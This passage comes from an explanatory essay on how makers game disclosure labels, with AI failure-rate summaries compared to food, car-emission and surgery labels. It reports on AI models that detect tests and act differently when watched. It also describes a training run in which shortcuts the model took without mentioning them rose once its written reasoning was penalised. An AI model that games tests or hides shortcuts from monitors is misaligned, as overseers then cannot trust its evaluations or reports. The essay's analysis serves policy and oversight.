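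They also doubt that simplifying disclosures would make them work, because many decisions are complicated and a short notice has to leave out things that matter. Each notice also competes for attention with all the others a person receives. Lawmakers keep adding notices anyway, because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than bans. A notice can then take the place of a rule that would have protected people better.

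Much of the evidence on buyers fits this account. About half of shoppers hadn't noticed even the best French label, and those who could read it correctly didn't necessarily buy differently. Ho and colleagues mention a study in which report cards on nursing homes led patients to better homes, but only minimally. The leading counterexample, the Los Angeles hospital result, is now in serious doubt.

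A label can work even if most buyers ignore it. Someone in Chile who never looks at a package still eats yogurt with less sugar. A journalist can compare companies' figures and publish the worst, and a regulator can check a company's statement and penalize the company if it is false. They need to read the label only once on behalf of everyone else, and they have more time and expertise than a shopper in a supermarket.

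Disclosure can work even when many people don't read it, but buyers' reactions still matter. In Chile, makers were more likely to change a recipe when they stood to lose more sales because of a label. A company has little reason to act if it expects no reaction from customers, the press or the authorities. Journalists can also pass on bad figures as easily as good ones. One bad figure was the drop in ChatGPT's false claims, which was given without a starting rate.

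The reply works better for mandatory labels than for voluntary ones. In the French trial, manufacturers decided whether to take part, and products without a label lost no significant sales. Dubois and colleagues think it plausible that these were the less healthy products. A company with a poor record can therefore leave off the label without losing many sales, and its rivals' labels won't put much pressure on it.

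### Do the conditions hold for AI?

A generic disclaimer doesn't help buyers choose between chatbots, because every chatbot can carry the same words. It also doesn't give companies a reason to reduce errors, because they would have to keep the disclaimer anyway. A behavior summary with failure rates could do either, but only under conditions that are easier to meet for food labels than for AI.

Food labels rely on settled measures, so two laboratories that test the same cereal should find about the same amount of sugar. A chatbot's failure rate, however, depends heavily on how testers choose the questions and count the errors. The dog app is easier to measure because a public body could run every such app on the same photographs. For chatbots, that body could start with narrow subjects that have checkable answers, such as drug interactions.

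The products also have to be comparable, and different enough for the choice to matter. In the French trial, Nutri-Score seemed to work best for fresh prepared foods, where nutritional quality varied most, though the researchers tested only four categories. Chatbots meet both conditions fairly well, because people can ask several of them the same tax question and the answers differ in quality. An employee who has to use the company's chatbot can't choose another, but the summary can still help them decide which answers to check.

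Labels had the most effect on cereals, which people misjudged, and less on soft drinks, which they already knew were sugary. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people also misjudge where AI fails, so a summary that corrects these beliefs gives readers more new information than a sugar warning on cola does.

The information also has to reach people when they are making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores to people looking for somewhere to eat. Intentions to buy from restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others, and an alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to receive a second one, so the disclosure seems to have influenced both consumers' choices and restaurants' hygiene.

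An AI user decides many times a day whether to accept an answer, while a food shopper chooses once, at the shelf. The relevant line of the label therefore has to appear next to the answer, as in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment.

Finally, a label can lead to a better product only if the maker can fix the problem it reports. Some AI failures are fairly easy to fix. If a chatbot often gets local building rules wrong, the company may be able to connect it to an official database or have it decline such questions. Other failures are harder to fix, because retraining a model to remove one weakness can create another. Publishing the failure rate still helps users work around a weakness the company can't remove, but it also gives the company a reason to look for ways to improve the figure without improving the product.

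## How do disclosers game labels, and what limits it?

Gaming a label means making it look better without improving what it should measure. The simplest way is to publish the good figures and leave out the bad ones. In theory this should fail, because buyers would assume the worst about any company that withheld figures.

### Why silence should give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each developed this argument. Suppose five companies sell dog apps that get 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 out of 100 photographs wrong. Buyers know these five rates but not which app has which. If no company publishes its rate, buyers assume each app has the average, 6, so the company with 2 errors gains by publishing. The average for the other four is then 7, so the company with 4 errors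 has a reason to publish too.

| Errors per 100 at the silent companies | What buyers assume about each | Best silent company, which gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 8, 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | None, because silence now reveals the figure |

In general, a company with failure rate q publishes if

q < the average failure rate of the companies that stay silent

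and each company that publishes raises that average for the rest. A government would then only have to ban false figures, and competition would bring out the true ones.

The argument holds only if publishing is cheap, published figures are true, and buyers know that each company has a figure to publish. If some companies have never tested their apps, the company with the worst figure can withhold it and be mistaken for one of them. Buyers also have to notice when a figure is missing and draw the right conclusion.

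Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested that last condition in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number and could show it to a second player or leave the message blank. The second player earned more for guessing the number accurately, and the first earned more when the guess was high. First players mostly showed high numbers and often hid low ones. When the message was blank, second players guessed too high on average, although they should have assumed the number was very low. First players therefore earned more by hiding low numbers. Second players became more suspicious of blank messages when they learned the true number after every round.

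App buyers rarely get that kind of feedback, because nobody later tells them the missing failure rate. In the French supermarket trial, too, products without a nutrition label had no significant drop in sales. VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

### True figures in a difficult form

A law can force companies to publish information, but they may still choose how hard it is to read. In an experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), the first player had to report a secret number truthfully but could present it as a long sum that the second player had to work out. First players chose a complex report more than half the time, and they usually benefited because second players made systematic mistakes.

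The researchers changed their account of why this worked. In 2018 they wrote that the second players understood that complexity was hiding bad news and still got the number wrong. The published version of *Complex Disclosure* says that people may not realize why the information is complex, or may overestimate their ability to work out the number. If overconfidence is the cause, warning readers to be suspicious would not help much, and a rule about the format would help more.

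Some companies write complex reports because they have more to explain. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, studied what companies tell investors and found that complexity does not simply rise as performance gets worse. A 319-page system card is therefore weak evidence that a developer is hiding something, though a lay user who can't find the failure rate is no better off if the developer meant well.

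### Tuning the product to the test

The official figures that European car buyers see for fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions come from a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has for years compared these figures with fuel use on the road. In 2015 the ICCT expected cars to exceed their official figures by about 50% in 2020 if the old test stayed in use. It recommended a newer test but warned that the newer test might have its own loopholes.

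The EU introduced the new test in 2017, and the gap fell from 33% to 8% in 2018, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024). Over the next four years, official emissions fell by 7.3% and emissions on the road by only 2.3%, which implies that the gap had grown to about 14% by 2022.

A gap between laboratory and on-road results doesn't by itself prove gaming, because no laboratory test can match how every motorist drives. A gap that widens while the test stays the same is better evidence, since it suggests that carmakers found improvements that help more in the laboratory than on the road. Changes in how people drive could also explain part of the widening.

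Plug-in hybrids have a far larger gap. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports figures that the campaign group Transport and Environment based on fuel meter data from 220,000 cars. Hybrids registered in 2023 had an official rating of 28 grams of CO2 per kilometer but emitted 138. For those registered in 2024, the rating fell to 24 while actual emissions rose to 145.

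Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* explains that much of this gap comes from the official formula, which assumes that owners charge their cars more often than they do. Carmakers didn't have to cheat to benefit from the formula, but they have asked the EU to cancel a correction planned for 2027.

AI developers can also tune a model to a test. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and its ranking is influential in the industry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising the Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made of questions similar to the Arena's, but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. The researchers estimate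 that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third.

### Products that recognize the test

Volkswagen went further than tuning its diesel cars for the US emissions test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected the test and turned pollution controls fully on only during testing. AI models can also detect tests, even if nobody designed them to.

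OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task, such as whether someone will grade the answer. It saw this reasoning increase across alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI notes that metagaming is harmless by itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring. The model may also stop writing such thoughts down, so testers can't rely on its written reasoning to show whether it noticed the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on the same problem in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

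How much test detection distorts a behavior summary probably depends on the kind of failure. A model can be more careful, more honest or less inclined to cut corners when someone seems to be watching, but detecting a test doesn't help it give the date of a treaty it never learned. Figures on conduct therefore deserve more suspicion than figures on factual errors.

Google described an accident in October 2026 that shows how a report can look better while the behavior stays the same. AI models sometimes take shortcuts in training, meeting a task's literal requirements without doing the intended work. Developers read the reasoning that models write out to learn how they reached their answers. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that openly discussed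 shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. No one intended to deceive, but training penalized admitting a shortcut, so it reduced the admissions more than the behavior. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Regulators could make the same mistake if they punish companies that report high failure rates but not companies that never measured theirs.

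### Stopping just past the threshold

Alé-Chilet and Moshary (2022), in *Beyond Consumer Switching*, found that Chilean cereals bunched just below the limits for a warning label. In 2016, those limits were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. According to Chicago Booth's *To Encourage Healthy Eating, Make It about Rebellion*, 13% of cereals were below the calorie limit before the labeling law, and 28% were soon afterwards. Companies also could not advertise a product over the limit on television programs popular with children.

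These were real changes to recipes, and the cereal people bought had 4% fewer calories as a result of the law. But makers can game the label by cutting sugar only to just below the limit. The label doesn't distinguish such a cereal from one with hardly any sugar, and buyers may not either. Alé-Chilet and Moshary give the example of Froot Loops going from 12 grams of sugar per serving to 9. This helps someone who would have bought Frosted Flakes, with 10 grams, but harms someone who switches from Cheerios, which they count as having none. Some makers also replaced sugar with artificial sweeteners, whose effects on health are less clear.

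A quality mark for AI systems that fail in fewer than 5% of cases would encourage the same response. The maker of the dog app could fix the 11 easiest of the app's 60 errors, all on whole dogs, and cut the failure rate from 6% to 4.9%. The app would earn the mark while still getting 24% of the hidden dogs wrong. Printing the two rates instead of a mark removes the threshold and the maker's reason to stop just below it.

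### Choosing the cases

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart bypass surgery that showed how many patients of each surgeon or hospital had died. A surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon has 100 ordinary patients, of whom 2 die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 3 die. The death rate is 5 out of 120, or 4.2%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 very sick patients, the rate drops to 2% with no change in skill.

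The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon knows more about a patient than the adjustment can include. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than the comparison would predict, as measured by hospital spending on them the year before, which was roughly 4% to 5% lower. Patients also benefited from ending up at hospitals better suited to their condition. On balance, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients. The researchers limit this conclusion to the short run.

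An AI developer can game a label by choosing which tests to publish, without turning anyone away. A company could publish only GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems and omit its roughly 21% on paid freelance work without stating anything false.

A discloser can also choose which model to report. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

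Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. In symbols, with N scores s₁ to s_N for equally good models:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. Suppose the dog app's maker tests 20 versions, each on a different set of 100 photographs, and all of them have a true failure rate of 6%. The luckiest version will make only about 2 errors on average, so the company can publish "2% wrong" for an app that is wrong three times as often. With 1,000 photographs per version, the luckiest would have a rate of about 4.6%. Larger tests reduce the effect but don't remove it.

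Singh and colleagues tried this on the real website. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck alone could account for a difference that was enough to move the model up the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that difference may be real, in which case users benefit when the company releases the better version.

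The size of the advantage is uncertain. In one place, the paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another as about 50 points from testing 20. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize and began the study after its own model seemed to appear too rarely on the site. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is easy to repeat.

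### False reports and honest disclosures that backfire

All these methods can produce true figures, but a company that fills in its own label can also get it wrong. Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to declare which data their apps collect, and it displays their answers as a privacy label in the App Store. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, opened 1,687 apps and recorded what they sent over the internet. At least 276 (16%) transmitted data that their labels did not declare.

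The true share is probably higher, because the researchers started the apps but didn't use them. Some developers may have lied, but others may not have known what the advertising software inside their app was collecting. Similarly, a firm that builds a product on another company's AI model could repeat a failure rate it has never checked.

Developers of advanced AI also judge their own products in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, point out that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes for its own system. Google DeepMind had published its case that its models were unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims by deception), which allowed the reviewers to examine it and find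 substantive new concerns that affected how much the case covered.

Even a true disclosure can make matters worse if the discloser then feels freer to mislead. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

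| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, and the guesser didn't know | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, and the guesser knew | $24 | $18 |

People who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by $6 on average instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses ended up higher than without the disclosure. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and because having given fair warning made exaggeration feel more acceptable.

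"AI can make mistakes" is a fair warning of the same kind. A company that displays it might feel freer to advertise its chatbot as an expert, or feel less pressure to reduce errors. The experiment can't show that companies do this, because the advisers were individuals guessing about coins and the disclosure was about their pay. The possibility is still a reason to check a company's advertisements as well as its label.

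### Writing the rules

A company doesn't need to game a label if the law doesn't cover its product. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the technology industry had heavy input into many state chatbot bills. Some of those enacted this year exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six bills from the spring that closely resembled one another and an earlier Oregon law. Five exempted chatbots that are part of another service, an exemption that could cover Google's and Meta's chatbots. The most restrictive bills allowed only the state's attorney general to enforce them, so a harmed user could not sue. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Nebraska and Hawaii, where its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing.

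Companies know their products and can point out real drafting problems. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that some of the rules on minors would force companies to check users' ages and so collect more personal data. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions, so it is still unclear where the shared wording came from.

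A law on failure rates would be open to the same influence, and the most important choices would look technical: which products it covers, which questions testers ask and what they count as an error. For example, exempting chatbots inside other services would exclude an assistant built into a search engine, no matter how many people relied on it.

### Fixed tests and outside testers

A company loses most of its freedom to game a figure if someone else decides how to produce it. A public body could set which kinds of questions to ask, what unit to count and how to treat refusals. These choices can change a failure rate many times over even when nobody is gaming it, so standardizing them would also make honest figures comparable.

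A fixed test becomes easier to game over time. Europe's new fuel test sharply cut the gap between official and real-world fuel use, but the gap began to widen again within a few years. AI developers can adapt faster than carmakers, because a model trained on the test questions can reproduce memorized answers. The public body would therefore have to keep its questions secret and replace them regularly. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and replacing questions makes scores from different years harder to compare.

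Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. A less restrictive rule would let a company test as many versions as it likes, then retest the one it chose once on new questions and publish only that result. In the example with 20 dog apps, the lucky version would score about 6% on the retest.

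Outside testers remove the company's control over the result but can have their own interests. A testing firm that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, while a rival like Cohere has a reason to be harsh. Outside testers also need access, which the company may grant on its own terms. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by assigning the tester and collecting the fee from the company.

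### Checks on the product as sold

The version that a company submits for testing may differ from the one its customers use. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that a model on the Arena's public ranking matched the one available to the public. The ICCT has long wanted inspectors to test cars picked at random from production. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the organization said the gap between road emissions and the official figure grew much less in the United States because of independent tests of cars in use. It also proposed a legal limit on that gap.

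Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records the fuel or electricity they use on the road. The European Commission must use the data to monitor whether official values stay realistic, according to the European Environment Agency. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) draws on meters in about 8 million cars. Data on that scale showed that the assumption about charging hybrids was false, which no laboratory test could have revealed. newmobility.news (2026) reports that hybrids registered between 2021 and 2023 exceeded their official CO2 figure by an average of 99 grams per kilometer.

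Inspectors could test a chatbot by opening ordinary accounts and asking questions without announcing themselves. If a company claims that 2 in 100 answers on a subject are wrong and the true figure is 4, inspectors who checked 1,000 answers would find about 40 errors instead of 20, too large a difference to put down to luck. The questions would have to read like those of real users, in case the model responds differently to obvious tests.

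Such checks work poorly for rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain no example about 90% of the time. Finding these failures requires something like the fuel meter, applied to large numbers of real conversations. People tell chatbots about their health and marriages, so this would intrude on privacy far more than recording fuel use does.

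### Penalties and the entry "not tested"

A check changes a company's behavior only if a bad result has consequences. Suppose a false figure earns the company G, the chance of detection is p and the fine is F. Publishing the false figure is a losing bet only if

p × F > G

If a misleading figure is worth $10 million to the discloser and has a 5% chance of being detected, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it. Raising the chance of detection to 50% lowers that threshold to $20 million, so frequent checks with moderate fines can deter as well as rare checks with enormous ones.

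Companies must be fined for false or missing figures, never for high ones. Google's accident shows what can happen otherwise. Companies also need to be able to correct honest mistakes, as OpenAI did with the health results in its GPT-6 Astra card. If a correction brought the same fine as a lie, companies would have a reason to hide the errors they found. Fines that are too severe could lead companies to inflate their failure rates, much as Proposition 65 led businesses to post unnecessary warnings.

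Leaving information out is the hardest form of gaming to punish, because there is no false statement to point to. A fixed list of entries makes omissions visible. The *Google Transparency Report*, from the university research center Stanford CRFM, scores what Google reveals about its models on a set list of questions and prints "Not disclosed" where information is missing. A behavior summary could print "Questions about drug doses: not tested", so that readers don't have to notice the omission themselves. The players in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment were bad at noticing omissions.

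A "not tested" entry could backfire if companies truthfully used it for tests they had avoided because they expected to fail. Small companies with little money for testing would also look worse than large ones with poor products. A regulator could require a few tests, such as drug-dose tests for chatbots that answer medical questions, and pay for them when a small company can't. Readers might still take "not tested" to mean that nobody has found a problem. "Nobody has checked how often these answers are wrong" is longer but harder to misread, and a comprehension test could show whether it is worth the extra space.
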